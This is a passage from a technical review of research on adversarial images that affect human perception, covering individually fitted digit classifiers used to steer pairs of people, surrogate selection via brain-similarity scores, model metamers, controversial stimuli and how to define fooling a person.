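For nearly 80 per cent of the images, at least four fifths of the answers named one of the two intended digits. Wei and colleagues call an image a "success" if each of the two digits got at least 10 per cent of the answers, and a "bias" if one of them got less. Each image got six answers, so one answer is 17 per cent of the total, and one mistaken answer can turn a bias into a success. The success rate depended heavily on the pair of digits. It was above 35 per cent for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3 per cent for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8.

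The images made from disagreements can also be used to compare the classifiers, because each classifier pulled towards a different digit. The table shows roughly what share of people's answers matched each classifier's digit.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary digits (%) | Answers naming its digit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CORnet-Z | 98.9 | almost 60 |
| Small VGG | 98.2 | almost 60 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 98.3 | 30 |
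| Vision transformer | 97.2 | 30 |
| Logistic regression | 92.7 | 20 |

These scores are relative because every image set two classifiers against each other, so the average over all five could not have exceeded 50 per cent. But the same diffusion model produced every image, so the differences must come from the classifiers. The choice of surrogate evidently still matters under a naturalness constraint.

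CORnet-Z, a small convolutional network with four stages that correspond to V1, V2, V4 and IT, also did best on the images made with a single classifier. But VGG, an ordinary convolutional network, did about as well in the direct contest, so the brain-inspired design gave CORnet-Z little if any advantage there. Accuracy doesn't explain the ranking either, since the perceptron matched VGG on ordinary digits but had half its influence. *Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary* found that networks with the same accuracy on MNIST behave differently on images that lie between two digits.

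The two best classifiers both use convolution, which seems to contradict the preference Veerabadran and colleagues found for perturbations from self-attention models. This is weak evidence about architecture, because the only self-attention network tested was tiny, trained only on digits, and less accurate than either convolutional network.

### Fitting a network to a group and to one person

Wei and colleagues then continued training the classifiers, using whatever people had answered as the correct label. If a person gave the answer $c_i$ to image $x_i$, training minimises

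$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(c_i \,|\, x_i)$$

The researchers trained the group model on an equal mixture of everyone's answers and ordinary MNIST digits. They then fine-tuned a copy of it for each person, using half that person's own answers, a quarter the group's answers and a quarter ordinary digits. They kept a fifth of the data for validation.

Fitting to the group's answers raised accuracy in predicting people's answers to the generated images by about 20 percentage points, but accuracy on ordinary digits almost didn't change. Fitting to an individual's answers added about 5 points in predicting that person's answers. It helped for 241 of the 246 people, mostly on images that people disagreed about.

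The 20-point gain is partly due to low initial accuracy. When two classifiers give an image different labels, at most one can match a person's answer, so their average accuracy on such images can't exceed 50 per cent. The vision transformer and the perceptron, which had influenced people less than the convolutional networks, improved most. Logistic regression, which can only add up weighted pixel values, improved least.

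The fitted networks also became better at predicting which images people would disagree about. The measure is entropy,

$$-\sum_{y=0}^{9} p(y|x)\log p(y|x)$$

which is zero when all the probability is on one digit and grows as it spreads out. For VGG, the rank correlation between the network's entropy and that of people's answers rose from 0.08 to 0.74 after group fitting. The filter had fixed VGG's own confidence in advance for the 30 per cent or so of images made with VGG, which may have lowered the first figure. The second is high for a comparison with only about six answers per image.

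The extra 5 points for individuals are harder to interpret. A model could gain them by learning how a person sees particular strokes, or by learning that the person presses 9 whenever a digit is unclear. Some of the gain could also come from the additional training itself, since no control model received the same amount on another person's answers.

Wei and colleagues looked for lasting differences between participants by sorting them into eight clusters. A model fitted to one person predicted people in the same cluster better than people outside it. But the researchers formed the clusters based on how well each person's model predicted everyone else, so this result partly follows from the method.

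*Decision-Margin Consistency* notes that the same person may also respond differently to the same picture on different trials, because of noise in perception, decision-making or attention. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) accordingly treats the distribution of answers over many trials, rather than any single answer, as the reproducible part of behaviour. If two people each read an image as 3 half the time and as 7 half the time, they will give different answers half the time without differing in any lasting way. Showing each person the same images several times would reveal how much of the disagreement between people is stable, but Wei and colleagues report no such repeats.

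### Natural images and faces

The natural-image version used nine ImageNet categories, as Gaziv and colleagues had. The classifiers were single layers on top of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and only these layers changed during fitting. The researchers computed the disagreement in CLIP's internal code, and a second diffusion model turned the resulting code into a picture. The images most likely to divide people were between bird and monkey, crab and insect, or frog and turtle.

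Group fitting raised prediction accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and individual fitting raised it by about 2 more. Both gains are smaller than for digits. A single adjustable layer can learn less than a whole network, so the smaller gains are not evidence that people differ less over animals. Wei and colleagues did not use natural images to steer pairs of people.

The same group studied facial expressions in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They showed 1,678 generated faces for 200 milliseconds each and asked people to choose among six emotions. After exclusions, they had 22,450 answers from 66 people. Group fitting improved three networks by 5, 14 and 35 points, and individual fitting added 2.5, 3.5 and 1 point respectively. This study also tested only prediction. In all three domains,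 fitting to a person's own answers added only a few points beyond group fitting.

### Images built for two people

The manipulation experiment took place in a laboratory, with 18 new participants in six groups of three. Everyone in a group was paired with both of the others, which made 18 pairs. The experiment had two rounds:

1. Each person named the digits in about 500 images from the existing set, with the ten digits roughly balanced. The researchers fitted an individual model to each person's answers.
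2. For each pair, they generated about 180 new images, using the loss above with the two people's models as the two classifiers. One model had to favour digit $o_1$ and the other $o_2$. Both people then named the digits in these images.

An image counted as a success if the two people each chose a different one of the two target digits. It was a bias if both chose the same target, and a failure if either chose any other digit. Successes included cases where each person chose the digit meant for the other, so the researchers also calculated the "targeted ratio", the share of successes in which both people chose the digit meant for them.

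Successes rose by about 3 percentage points from the first round of images, biases rose by 1, and failures fell by 4. The targeted ratio rose by about 12 points and improved for nearly every pair. The paper reports p < 0.001 for the gains in successes and in the targeted ratio, but shows the underlying rates only in a bar chart.

This comparison included unfitted surrogates only indirectly, through the first-round images, which unfitted classifiers had produced. In the second round, nobody saw new images from unfitted classifiers or from the group model. Nobody saw images built for other people either, although each group had a third member who could have viewed the images made for the other two.

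This gap matters for the success rate because a model fitted to the whole group should already be better at finding digits that people in general find ambiguous, and more ambiguous digits produce more disagreements. Two group models might even be enough to produce the 3-point gain. *Human-like individual differences emerge from random weight initializations in neural networks* reports that networks trained on the same digit task from different random starting points differ much as people do. Testing people on images built from two such networks would show whether the gain needed any individual data.

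The targeted ratio is less affected by image ambiguity. Suppose that two people respond to an image in the same way, each choosing $o_1$ with probability $a$ and $o_2$ otherwise. The chance that both choose as intended is $a(1-a)$, and the chance that both choose the opposite is $(1-a)a$. These are equal for any $a$, so the expected ratio is 50 per cent. A surrogate with no information about the two people can't systematically do better, however ambiguous its images are. The rise therefore suggests that the individual models had learned real differences between people.

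Those differences could still reflect habits of answering. If one person tends to press 9 for anything between 4 and 9, a model can exploit this by always assigning 9 to that person and 4 to the other. The effect of such a habit would cancel out if each person were assigned each digit in a pair equally often. The researchers balanced the images for each pair of people as much as possible, but they don't say whether they also balanced who was assigned which digit.

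The effect on each person was also smaller than 12 points may suggest. If the ratio started from the 50 per cent expected by chance, it rose to about 62. Suppose that every image was equally ambiguous and that each person chose the intended digit with probability $a$. Then

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + (1-a)^2} = 0.62$$

which gives $a \approx 0.56$. Each person would have leaned towards the intended digit by only 6 points. The same ratio would result if 24 per cent of the successes reflected firm differences between the two people and the rest were coin tosses. Repeated presentations could tell these possibilities apart.

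Wei and colleagues describe the result as precise manipulation at low cost. The method does need only about 500 answers per person, but "precise" overstates its accuracy, because more than a third of the successes go in the opposite direction from the one intended.

*Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) has a control that the manipulation test lacks. It adapts a general model of perceived similarity to each of eight people, then fine-tunes models of each person's brain responses with both the general and the personal version. Comparing the two separates the benefit of matching people in general from the benefit of matching one person. The same comparison would be easy to add to a second round of digits.

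### Ambiguous digits and clear photographs

Influencing someone's answer is much easier when the picture is ambiguous. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, perturbations of limited size had to change what people saw in a clear photograph. Wei's generator could create the whole image, and both targets were already plausible readings of it.

A lean of 6 points is about the size of the effect Veerabadran and colleagues found in their paired comparisons, and it would barely show if people had to name clear photographs. The experiment shows that people place the boundary between two digits slightly differently and that a model can learn some of these differences. It provides little evidence about whether a confident percept can be changed in one person but not in another.

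Wei and colleagues describe a variant that comes closer to this question, adding a penalty $\alpha\|x - x_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ to the loss to keep the new image near an existing digit $x_{\text{ref}}$. They show examples of these images but report no separate results for people. To be comparable with the experiments on photographs, the test would still need a firm limit on the distance from $x_{\text{ref}}$ and a starting digit that everyone reads the same way.

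Fitting answers may also be an inefficient way to get a surrogate for clear photographs. An attack follows the network's gradient, and training on the labels people choose shapes that gradient only indirectly. Linsley and colleagues used a "neural harmonizer" to train the gradient directly, penalising the network when its gradient departed from human importance maps for about 200,000 photographs. A harmonised ResNet-50 withstood perturbations about 60 per cent as large as those an adversarially trained ResNet-50 withstood, and it was more accurate on ordinary photographs. But the maps combine data from many people, so they don't show how individual viewers differ.

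## Whether similarity to the brain picks out good surrogates

Researchers can also use human data to choose a surrogate from existing networks. Public benchmarks rate hundreds of networks on how well they predict brain responses or reproduce people's mistakes. Most of these scores seem to be poor guides to which networks produce perturbations that carry over to people. The evidence is indirect, though, because the studies that compared the most networks did not show people the perturbations.

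### Equal accuracy, unequal fragility

In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) built encoding models of the human visual cortex from 14 standard networks. Eight were convolutional networks, three were vision transformers and three were trained on images paired with text (CLIP ResNet-50, BLIP2 and Nomic). For comparison, they added ResNet-50s adversarially trained at several perturbation budgets.

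The brain data came from a public collection of fMRI scans. fMRI tracks blood flow, which follows neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Four people had each seen the same 1,000 photographs three times. McNeal and Ratan Murty used the areas that respond most to faces, bodies and places. For each network, they used 485 of the photographs to fit a linear readout from its most predictive layer to the voxel responses, then tested the readout on the other 515.

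The networks predicted the responses almost equally well. When each score was divided by the highest score, the variance between networks was 0.001, a typical difference of about 3 per cent of the highest score.

Like Guo and colleagues, they also measured sensitivity, here as the largest change that a small perturbation can cause in the prediction $\hat r_i$ for voxel $i$:

$$s_i = \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \big|\hat r_i(x) - \hat r_i(x+\delta)\big|$$

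They searched twice for every image, once to raise the prediction and once to lower it, and kept the larger change. Predictions from the standard networks changed sharply even at an $\ell_2$ length of 1. In one example, a perturbation of length 5 pushed CLIP ResNet-50's predicted response for a face far outside the normal range, while shuffled noise of the same strength barely changed it. Predictions from robust networks changed much less, and BLIP2 was among the more stable standard networks.

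McNeal and Ratan Murty conclude that sensitivity is a better test of brain models than predictive accuracy because it separates them more clearly. But a measure that separates networks, such as their number of layers, doesn't necessarily show which is more like the brain. Researchers would need to know how sensitive the brain is before preferring the less sensitive network.

They argue that brain responses should hardly change under perturbations of length 5, because a pilot test indicated that people can't see them. But Guo and colleagues strongly changed the responses of single IT sites in monkeys with perturbations of average length 4, which casts doubt on this inference. A voxel pools a very large number of neurons and may well be steadier than a single site, but nobody knows how voxels respond to these perturbations. Robust networks were also slightly less sensitive than the monkey sites,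 so a network can be too steady to match the brain, not only too sensitive.

Standard and robust ResNet-50s predict these brain areas' responses to ordinary photographs about equally well, but only perturbations from the robust models had a large effect on people. Scoring the models on those predictions therefore could not have identified the better surrogates.

### Comparing directions of sensitivity

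Two networks can be equally sensitive and still respond to entirely different changes. To compare the directions, McNeal and Ratan Murty took the 50 most reliable voxels in each area and computed the Jacobian, the table of all the rates at which each predicted response changes with each pixel value:

$$J = \frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial x}, \qquad \hat r(x+\delta) - \hat r(x) \approx J\delta$$

It has 50 rows and 150,528 columns. A standard decomposition of this table lists directions in pixel space in order of how strongly they move the 50 predictions together. The first 50 directions make up the network's perturbation subspace. McNeal and Ratan Murty compared these subspaces in three ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

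- the cosine of the angle between the two networks' strongest directions;
- the share of one network's strongest direction that lies within the other's subspace;
- the average cosine of the angles between the two whole subspaces.

For pairs of standard networks, all three were close to zero. Robust networks overlapped more with one another, but only modestly with standard ones.

"Close to zero" needs a reference point here, because two random directions among 150,528 pixel values have a typical cosine of only about 0.002. A cosine of 0.05 would therefore be far above chance and still too small to be of much use to an attacker. For a single predicted response, suppose the source network has gradient $g_s$, the target network has gradient $g_t$, and the angle between them is $\varphi$. A small perturbation of length $\epsilon$ along $g_s$ changes the target's prediction by about

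$$\epsilon\,\|g_t\|\cos\varphi$$

A perturbation of this length can cause a change of at most $\epsilon\|g_t\|$, so the cosine is the fraction of that maximum that transfers.

The researchers also measured transfer directly, using single-step perturbations of length 5. Perturbations from standard networks had little effect on other networks. Those from robust networks transferred better, though they still had the most effect on the network they came from.

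Part of this difference follows from the formula. The cosine is the same in both directions, but the formula multiplies it by the sensitivity of the target network. Suppose that a standard network's gradient has length 1, a robust network's has length 0.1, and the cosine between them is 0.1. A perturbation of length 5 from the robust network then moves the standard network by 0.5, while one of the same length from the standard network moves the robust network by only 0.05. The robust network's perturbations seem to transfer better because the standard network is easier to move. The subspace comparison avoids this problem because it ignores the length of the gradients.

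Another weakness of McNeal and Ratan Murty's comparison is that all the robust networks were ResNet-50s that had gone through the same kind of training, while the standard networks differed in design and often in training data. Similar networks should agree more, so the comparison may exaggerate how much adversarial training brings networks' directions closer together. A fairer comparison would include several standard ResNet-50s trained from different random starts. Gaziv and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. They found that a standard model's perturbations lost more of their effect than a robust model's even on a near-identical network, so adversarial training probably does bring the directions closer together.

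### Larger perturbations for robust networks

In their last analysis, McNeal and Ratan Murty did not fix the perturbation budget but enlarged each perturbation until it moved its own network's prediction by about 1 unit. Robust networks needed much larger perturbations to produce this change, and these transferred well, especially to other robust networks.

This design favours robust networks. To move the source's prediction by 1 unit, a perturbation needs a length of about $1/\|g_s\|$. Its effect on the target is then about

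$$\frac{\|g_t\|}{\|g_s\|}\cos\varphi$$

With a cosine of 0.1 and gradients of equal length, a tenth of the effect transfers. With the same cosine but a source gradient a tenth as long as the target's, the full effect transfers. The formula shows why the steadier network has the advantage, but it holds only for small changes, so it can't predict the exact results for perturbations this large.

The control was noise of the same size, which had less effect, so size alone does not explain the result. But noise points in a random direction, so it would fail even if a standard network's perturbation worked when enlarged. A stricter control would scale the standard networks' perturbations to the same size. Another would blend in a photograph while keeping the change to that size, since blending worked better on people than perturbations from a weakly robust network did.

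The enlarged perturbations from robust networks look meaningful. Those meant to change the face area's response made pictures more or less face-like, and those meant to raise the place area's response turned people into parts of the background. The perturbations from BLIP2 didn't visibly change the pictures, but they were also much smaller, so the comparison doesn't show which network makes more meaningful changes at a given size.

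McNeal and Ratan Murty's only new human data came from the pilot test of whether people could detect changes of length 5. They collected no new brain responses and did not ask anyone what the altered pictures showed. The claim that robust networks capture directions that the brain is sensitive to is therefore a prediction, and the researchers offer the pictures for experiments that could test it.

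### Scores for larger collections of networks

Brain-Score is a public platform that compares networks with neural recordings and human behaviour. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) took 118 networks from it, with their results on 106 benchmarks. They attacked the networks by changing each pixel value by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 level, and checked whether the more human-like networks kept more of their accuracy.

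The average neural score explained at most 13 per cent of the differences in accuracy under attack. The average behavioural score explained 7 per cent at the smallest limit and had no significant relationship with accuracy at the other two. Many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the larger limits. This may be because adversarial training makes networks less accurate on ordinary images, and accurate networks tend to match people's answers more often. Someone who picked a surrogate by its behavioural score might pass over the robust networks.

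Adversarial training is the only feature of a surrogate shown to have a large effect on people, so a score that barely correlates with robustness is unlikely to identify the best surrogates. However, resisting an attack is a different property from producing perturbations that work on people. The study also ranks networks only by their resistance to tiny changes, because its limit of 1 level allows an $\ell_2$ length of at most about 1.5.

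A few benchmarks did much better than the averages. They included predictions of how neurons in V1 and V2 respond to textures, and tests of whether a network classifies images by shape when shape and texture conflict. Hoak and colleagues describe these benchmarks as measures of a preference for texture, but the conflict tests reward choosing shape. If used to choose surrogates, the conflict tests would have the known weaknesses of shape-bias scores. The researchers had to leave out seven VOneNets because the attack could not run on networks with that front end. They suspect that earlier work overestimated the robustness of VOneNets.

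Accuracy on ordinary photographs is an even simpler criterion, but it is misleading in a different way. Across the 283 networks that Linsley and colleagues attacked, the more accurate ones withstood larger perturbations (rank correlation 0.70), but successful perturbations fell less often on the parts of the object that people consider important (−0.53). The average correlation between the perturbation and a map of those parts was 0.38 for a network with 79 per cent accuracy and −0.15 for the most accurate network, at almost 90 per cent, so the latter's perturbations tended to avoid those parts.

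The most accurate network withstood perturbations nearly as large as adversarially trained ResNet-50s did, but the adversarially trained networks agreed moderately well with the human maps. Networks made resistant by scale are evidently fooled by different perturbations than those made resistant by adversarial training.

The human maps are an imperfect guide too. Unless a network was trained directly on such maps, attacks on it changed the background at least as much as the object, even if it was adversarially trained. But Gaziv and colleagues changed most people's answers using an adversarially trained network, so what a perturbation adds to an image seems to matter more than where it falls.

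Vision-language models also score well on similarity to the brain, but they are not obvious choices as surrogates. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites several studies in which CLIP and similar models predicted human brain activity better than other networks. However, CLIP ResNet-50 was the main example of fragility in McNeal and Ratan Murty's experiments.

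### Pictures that only the network finds equivalent

Model metamers test a network on pictures far from any photograph. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from random noise $x$ and changed it until a chosen stage of the network responded as it did to a photograph $x_0$:

$$\min_x \; \frac{\|A(x) - A(x_0)\|}{\|A(x_0)\|}$$

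$A$ stands for the activations at that stage. If the two pictures' activations match there, they match at every later stage too, and the network gives both pictures the same label. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than two random photographs' activations match each other, and the network gave it the same label as the original. They then asked people to sort the pictures into 16 categories. If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore when they recognise objects, people should recognise the metamers.

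Metamers from early stages looked much like the photographs. People recognised fewer of the metamers from later stages, and for the last stages recognition came close to the 6 per cent expected from guessing. This happened with all ten standard networks in the main tests, including those then ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of neural prediction. Many late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no reliable pattern. Neither training without labels nor training that made networks rely less on texture solved the problem.

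In all five networks that Feather and colleagues tested first, adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not, so the benefit came from the perturbations' adversarial directions. Forcing a standard network's metamers to be smooth also helped, but less than adversarial training did. People still recognised metamers from the late layers of robust networks clearly less often than natural photographs, and many were unrecognisable.

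In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) report figures for a similar comparison. They also built pictures that a network represents in the same way as a photograph, then asked people whether each one looked more like the photograph or the noise it had started from. People chose the photograph 5 per cent of the time for a standard ResNet-50 and 99.5 per cent of the time for one adversarially trained at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. When people had to match each picture to one of three photographs, they succeeded 38 per cent of the time with the standard network, near the 33 per cent expected by chance, and 99 per cent with the adversarially trained one. When the three photographs were similar, people still succeeded 97 per cent of the time with the adversarially trained network.

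These near-perfect figures are consistent with the gap Feather and colleagues found, because they come from easier tasks. A blurry brown shape can look more like a photograph of a dog than like random noise, and be easy to match to the photograph, even when people can't recognise it as a dog.

Nanda and colleagues also searched for pictures that a network represents the same way as a photograph but that look as different from it as possible. They found such pictures for almost every network, including robust ones. The same computer measure of visual similarity guided the search and judged its results, so the scores are partly circular. But the example pictures do look nothing like the originals.

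A metamer differs from the original photograph in ways the network ignores, while an adversarial perturbation changes what the network responds to most, so the two test opposite kinds of mismatch with human vision. For example, a network that recognises dogs only by their ears would have metamers showing ears surrounded by noise, which people might not recognise as dogs. Its adversarial perturbations would alter the ears, which people could see clearly. This network would do badly on the metamer test but might still be a useful surrogate.

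A network's robustness to attack also seems partly separate from how recognisable its metamers are to people. Across 26 visual networks, the more robust ones had more recognisable metamers (rank correlation 0.73), but mainly because the adversarially trained networks differed from all the others. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, were about equally robust. One had a model of V1 at the front, and the other filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution. People recognised the filtered version's metamers much more often.

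Brain-Score did not reliably predict recognition of metamers either. Its correlation with recognition was 0.10 for V1, 0.13 for V2, 0.40 for V4 and 0.45 for IT, and none of these was significant after correction for multiple tests. This is only weak evidence against a relationship. With 26 networks, an observed correlation of 0.45 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so the IT score may be somewhat informative.

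Other networks predicted human recognition much better. Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the other networks, whose average accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with people's accuracy across 219 network stages. They suggest using networks to screen for metamers that people won't recognise. But the correlation combines early and late stages. Both people and networks can recognise an early-stage metamer that looks like the original photograph, so part of the correlation would appear even if networks couldn't predict which late-stage metamers people recognise.

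For adversarial images, agreement between machines seems less informative. *SCOOTER* (2025) compared how many of four other networks each adversarial picture fooled with whether people noticed the manipulation, and found little relation between the two. Noticing a manipulation is different from being misled by it, since a picture can look obviously edited and still clearly show a dog. Even so, the result does not support replacing human tests with tests on networks.

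### Pictures on which networks disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, used a test that comes closer to measuring transfer to people. They optimised one picture on two networks at once, so that network A would detect category $a$ and not $b$, and network B would detect $b$ and not $a$. Starting from noise, they raised the score

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(a|x),\; 1-p_A(b|x),\; p_B(b|x),\; 1-p_B(a|x)\,\}$$

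where $p_A(a|x)$ is the probability that network A assigns to the presence of $a$ in picture $x$. The minimum is high only if all four conditions hold, and a picture counted as controversial if it reached at least 0.75. Both networks pull on the same pixels, so what people see in the result indicates which network's idea of its category is closer to theirs.

In the first experiment, 30 people looked at 720 such pictures of handwritten digits and 100 ordinary digits. They rated the probability of each digit separately, so they could report several digits or none. When both networks were standard classifiers, the pictures were usually meaningless to people. When one network had been adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget, traces of its digit became visible.

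The model that best predicted people's ratings learned a separate description of what each digit looks like and assigned each picture to the digit whose description made the picture most probable. Two other models that classified pictures by comparing or reconstructing them came next, along with the $\ell_2$-trained network. All the remaining networks did significantly worse.

The second experiment used seven models, small photographs in ten categories and 60 people. The model that best predicted people's ratings was a joint energy model, which is trained to classify images and to tell plausible images from implausible ones. It computes $\log\sum_y e^{z_y(x)}$ from its category scores $z_y(x)$ for an image $x$, and training makes this number high for natural images. The two adversarially trained networks came second, ahead of every standard classifier. No model in either experiment predicted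 a person's ratings as well as the average of the other participants' ratings did.

The ranking depended on which pictures were used. On the controversial ones alone, the joint energy model and the adversarially trained networks did about equally well. On ordinary photographs, the best predictor was a standard network, VGG-16, which did worse than all three on the full set. A benchmark of ordinary photographs would therefore have ranked the wrong network first for use as a surrogate.

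Golan and colleagues reached this result three years before Gaziv and colleagues steered people's answers with robust networks, and the two findings support the same conclusion. The earlier result also suggests using a joint energy model as the surrogate for perturbing clear photographs, which the main experiments on people have not tried. It is uncertain whether this would work, because controversial pictures start from noise and have no perturbation budget. The earlier study's photographs were also tiny, and it compared only seven models, so differences between individual networks could account for some of the ranking.

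### Straight paths and one-way mistakes

Two other papers add further measures of human-likeness. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, start from an earlier finding about how people see video. From frame to frame, a video traces a path through the space of all possible pictures. The path is very crooked in terms of pixels but straighter in human perception. For a network, $x_t$ is its response to frame $t$, $v_t = x_t - x_{t-1}$ is the change since the previous frame, and the curvature is the angle between successive changes:

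$$c_t = \arccos\!\left(\frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right)$$

An angle of zero means that the response keeps moving in the same direction.

Standard recognition networks, including vision transformers, made the path more crooked than it was in the pixels. Most adversarially trained networks made it straighter, but networks trained to withstand blur or other ordinary corruptions did not. In VOneNets, which have a V1 front end, the path became straighter until the stage that adds noise, then became very crooked. Turning the noise off reduced this effect but did not remove it. Because VOneNets are supposed to be robust, Harrington and colleagues suggest that adversarial training itself causes the straightening, rather than robustness in general.

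Among robust networks, the $\ell_2$-trained ones were straightest, which agrees with Gaziv and colleagues' report that $\ell_2$ training gave better surrogates. But the strength of $\ell_2$ training made little difference to straightness, so straightness doesn't explain why a training budget of 3 worked better on people than 1 or 10. A simple bank of filters modelled on early vision also straightened the path, although it can't recognise objects, so straightness can be at most one sign of a good surrogate.

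In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) studied mistakes that go mostly one way, such as labeling cats as dogs more often than dogs as cats. They compared people with networks on distorted photographs in 16 categories. A pair of categories $i$ and $j$ is lopsided when $C_{ij}$, the share of pictures of category $i$ labeled $j$, differs from $C_{ji}$. Breadth is the share of pairs that are lopsided, and strength is the average difference within those pairs.

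| | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.042 |
| All networks together | 0.54 | 0.141 |
| Networks trained on one kind of distortion | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on a mixture of noise | 0.58 | 0.025 |

People's mistakes were weakly lopsided across many pairs, while networks had strong one-way confusions in fewer pairs. The networks in the last two rows did not differ significantly from people on an overall score of lopsidedness. Their mistakes were also weakly lopsided, but in fewer pairs than people's. Some of this difference may arise because these networks made fewer mistakes than people did, and a pair with no mistakes in either direction can't be lopsided.

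The "robustness" in this study came from training on distortions. Caglar and colleagues leave adversarially trained networks to future work, so their result doesn't apply directly to the surrogates that affected people most. It does show that two systems can get the same score on human-likeness for different reasons. This could matter in choosing surrogates, because if a network classifies many kinds of picture into the same few categories, a perturbation targeting one of those categories may need to add very little that people would recognise.

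### The missing test on people

No published experiment since 2025 appears to have shown people perturbations from several surrogates with different human-likeness scores, all at the same perturbation budget. This is also true for vision-language models. In the closest recent study, Reznik and colleagues asked people about pictures on which robust networks disagreed, but they set no perturbation budget and included no standard networks for comparison. Gaziv and colleagues tested people at equal budgets with one standard and three robust ResNet-50s, but four networks are too few to tell whether any score predicts the effect.

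A suitable experiment need not be much larger than theirs. It would need about 30 networks to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between a score and the effect on people. If 119 people each judged 100 pictures, there would be about 400 answers per network, enough to estimate each network's success rate to within about 5 percentage points. The choice of networks would matter more than the number of participants. If half the networks were robust and half standard, any score that separated the two groups would seem to predict the effect, as happened with metamers. The experiment would therefore need enough robust networks to check whether the score still predicts the effect among them.

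## Whether people are fooled or the picture has changed

Experimenters who use a robust surrogate to alter a photograph of a dog score it as an error when people call the result a bird. This scoring is easy to defend if people correct themselves on a second look. But if they still see a bird however long they study the picture, calling them wrong requires a standard other than human judgement.

### The original photograph as the standard

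In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues defined an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake. They rejected the common definition, which requires that the input make a system disagree with people, and under which nobody could make an adversarial example for people. Some questions, such as whether a number is prime, have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. It is harder to say what object a perturbed photograph shows, because the picture no longer records a real scene.

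Their working rule was to count an answer as wrong if it differed from the label people had given the unaltered photograph. They assumed that the perturbation was too small to change the true category, and they relied on unhurried viewers to confirm this. If $h$ stands for the label most people give after a brief or a long look, a perturbation $\delta$ fools them when

$$h_{\text{brief}}(x+\delta) \neq h_{\text{long}}(x) \quad\text{while}\quad h_{\text{long}}(x+\delta) = h_{\text{long}}(x)$$

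The second condition is that people would answer differently if they had more time, which makes the answer they give after a brief look a mistake. This held for most of the 2018 pictures, whose effect largely disappeared when people looked for longer. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledged that fooling people without a time limit would require a better source of truth than human labels.

Gaziv and colleagues also scored answers against the original label. But their perturbations worked about as well with 800 milliseconds of viewing as with 100, which casts doubt on the second condition, though they did not test unlimited viewing. If people still don't see the dog after a long look, we can't use the 2018 rule to establish that they are wrong.

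A photograph records what was in front of the lens, which gives a standard that doesn't depend on viewers. Someone who sees a bird in the altered picture may be right about what it shows but wrong about what the photographer saw. Any good retouching misleads people about the original scene in this way, without exploiting a weakness in vision. Gaziv and colleagues asked for the label that best described the picture, so "bird" could be the correct answer to their question.

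Traces of the original category in an altered image also do not settle whether people are fooled or the picture has changed. One of the monkeys that Yuan and colleagues studied learned to identify the original category of altered faces after a month of training, so the alterations had not erased all traces of it. But an image can retain such traces and still show something else.

### Networks that miss a change people can see

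Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the opposite failure, in which a change alters what people see but the network keeps its old answer. They write $\mathcal{O}$ for people's judgement, which can also be that a picture shows nothing recognisable ($\bot$). For a network $f$ and an altered image $x^*$ within the perturbation budget, an "invariance adversarial example" satisfies

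$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \bot$$

With the familiar kind of adversarial example, the network's answer changes and researchers assume that people's answer does not.

Tramèr and colleagues made invariance examples from handwritten digits. For each image, a program found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it within the budget. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand within the same budget. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded on 37 per cent of its images and the researcher on 88 per cent.

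One of the networks they tested came with a mathematical proof that its accuracy would stay at 87 per cent or more under any change within that limit, assuming the original label remained correct. On the program's images, the network gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but matched people's labels only 63 per cent. On the handmade images, it matched people's labels 12 per cent of the time.

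A network can ignore such changes and still do well on ordinary digits because the collection is so tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in this collection, although it probably wouldn't help much with 8s elsewhere. Small changes hardly affect that number, so adversarial training can lead a network to rely on it.

Networks trained against larger perturbations agreed with people less often on these images. This might help explain why the network trained at a budget of 10 was a weaker surrogate for people than the one trained at 3. Nobody has checked whether the network trained at 10 is insensitive to visible changes in photographs.

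The table shows how the verdict on an altered photograph of a dog depends on the standard.

| People's answer | Network's answer | Standard: people's answer | Standard: original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Bird | Network wrong | Network wrong |
| Bird | Dog | Network wrong | People wrong |
| Bird | Bird | Nobody wrong | Both wrong |

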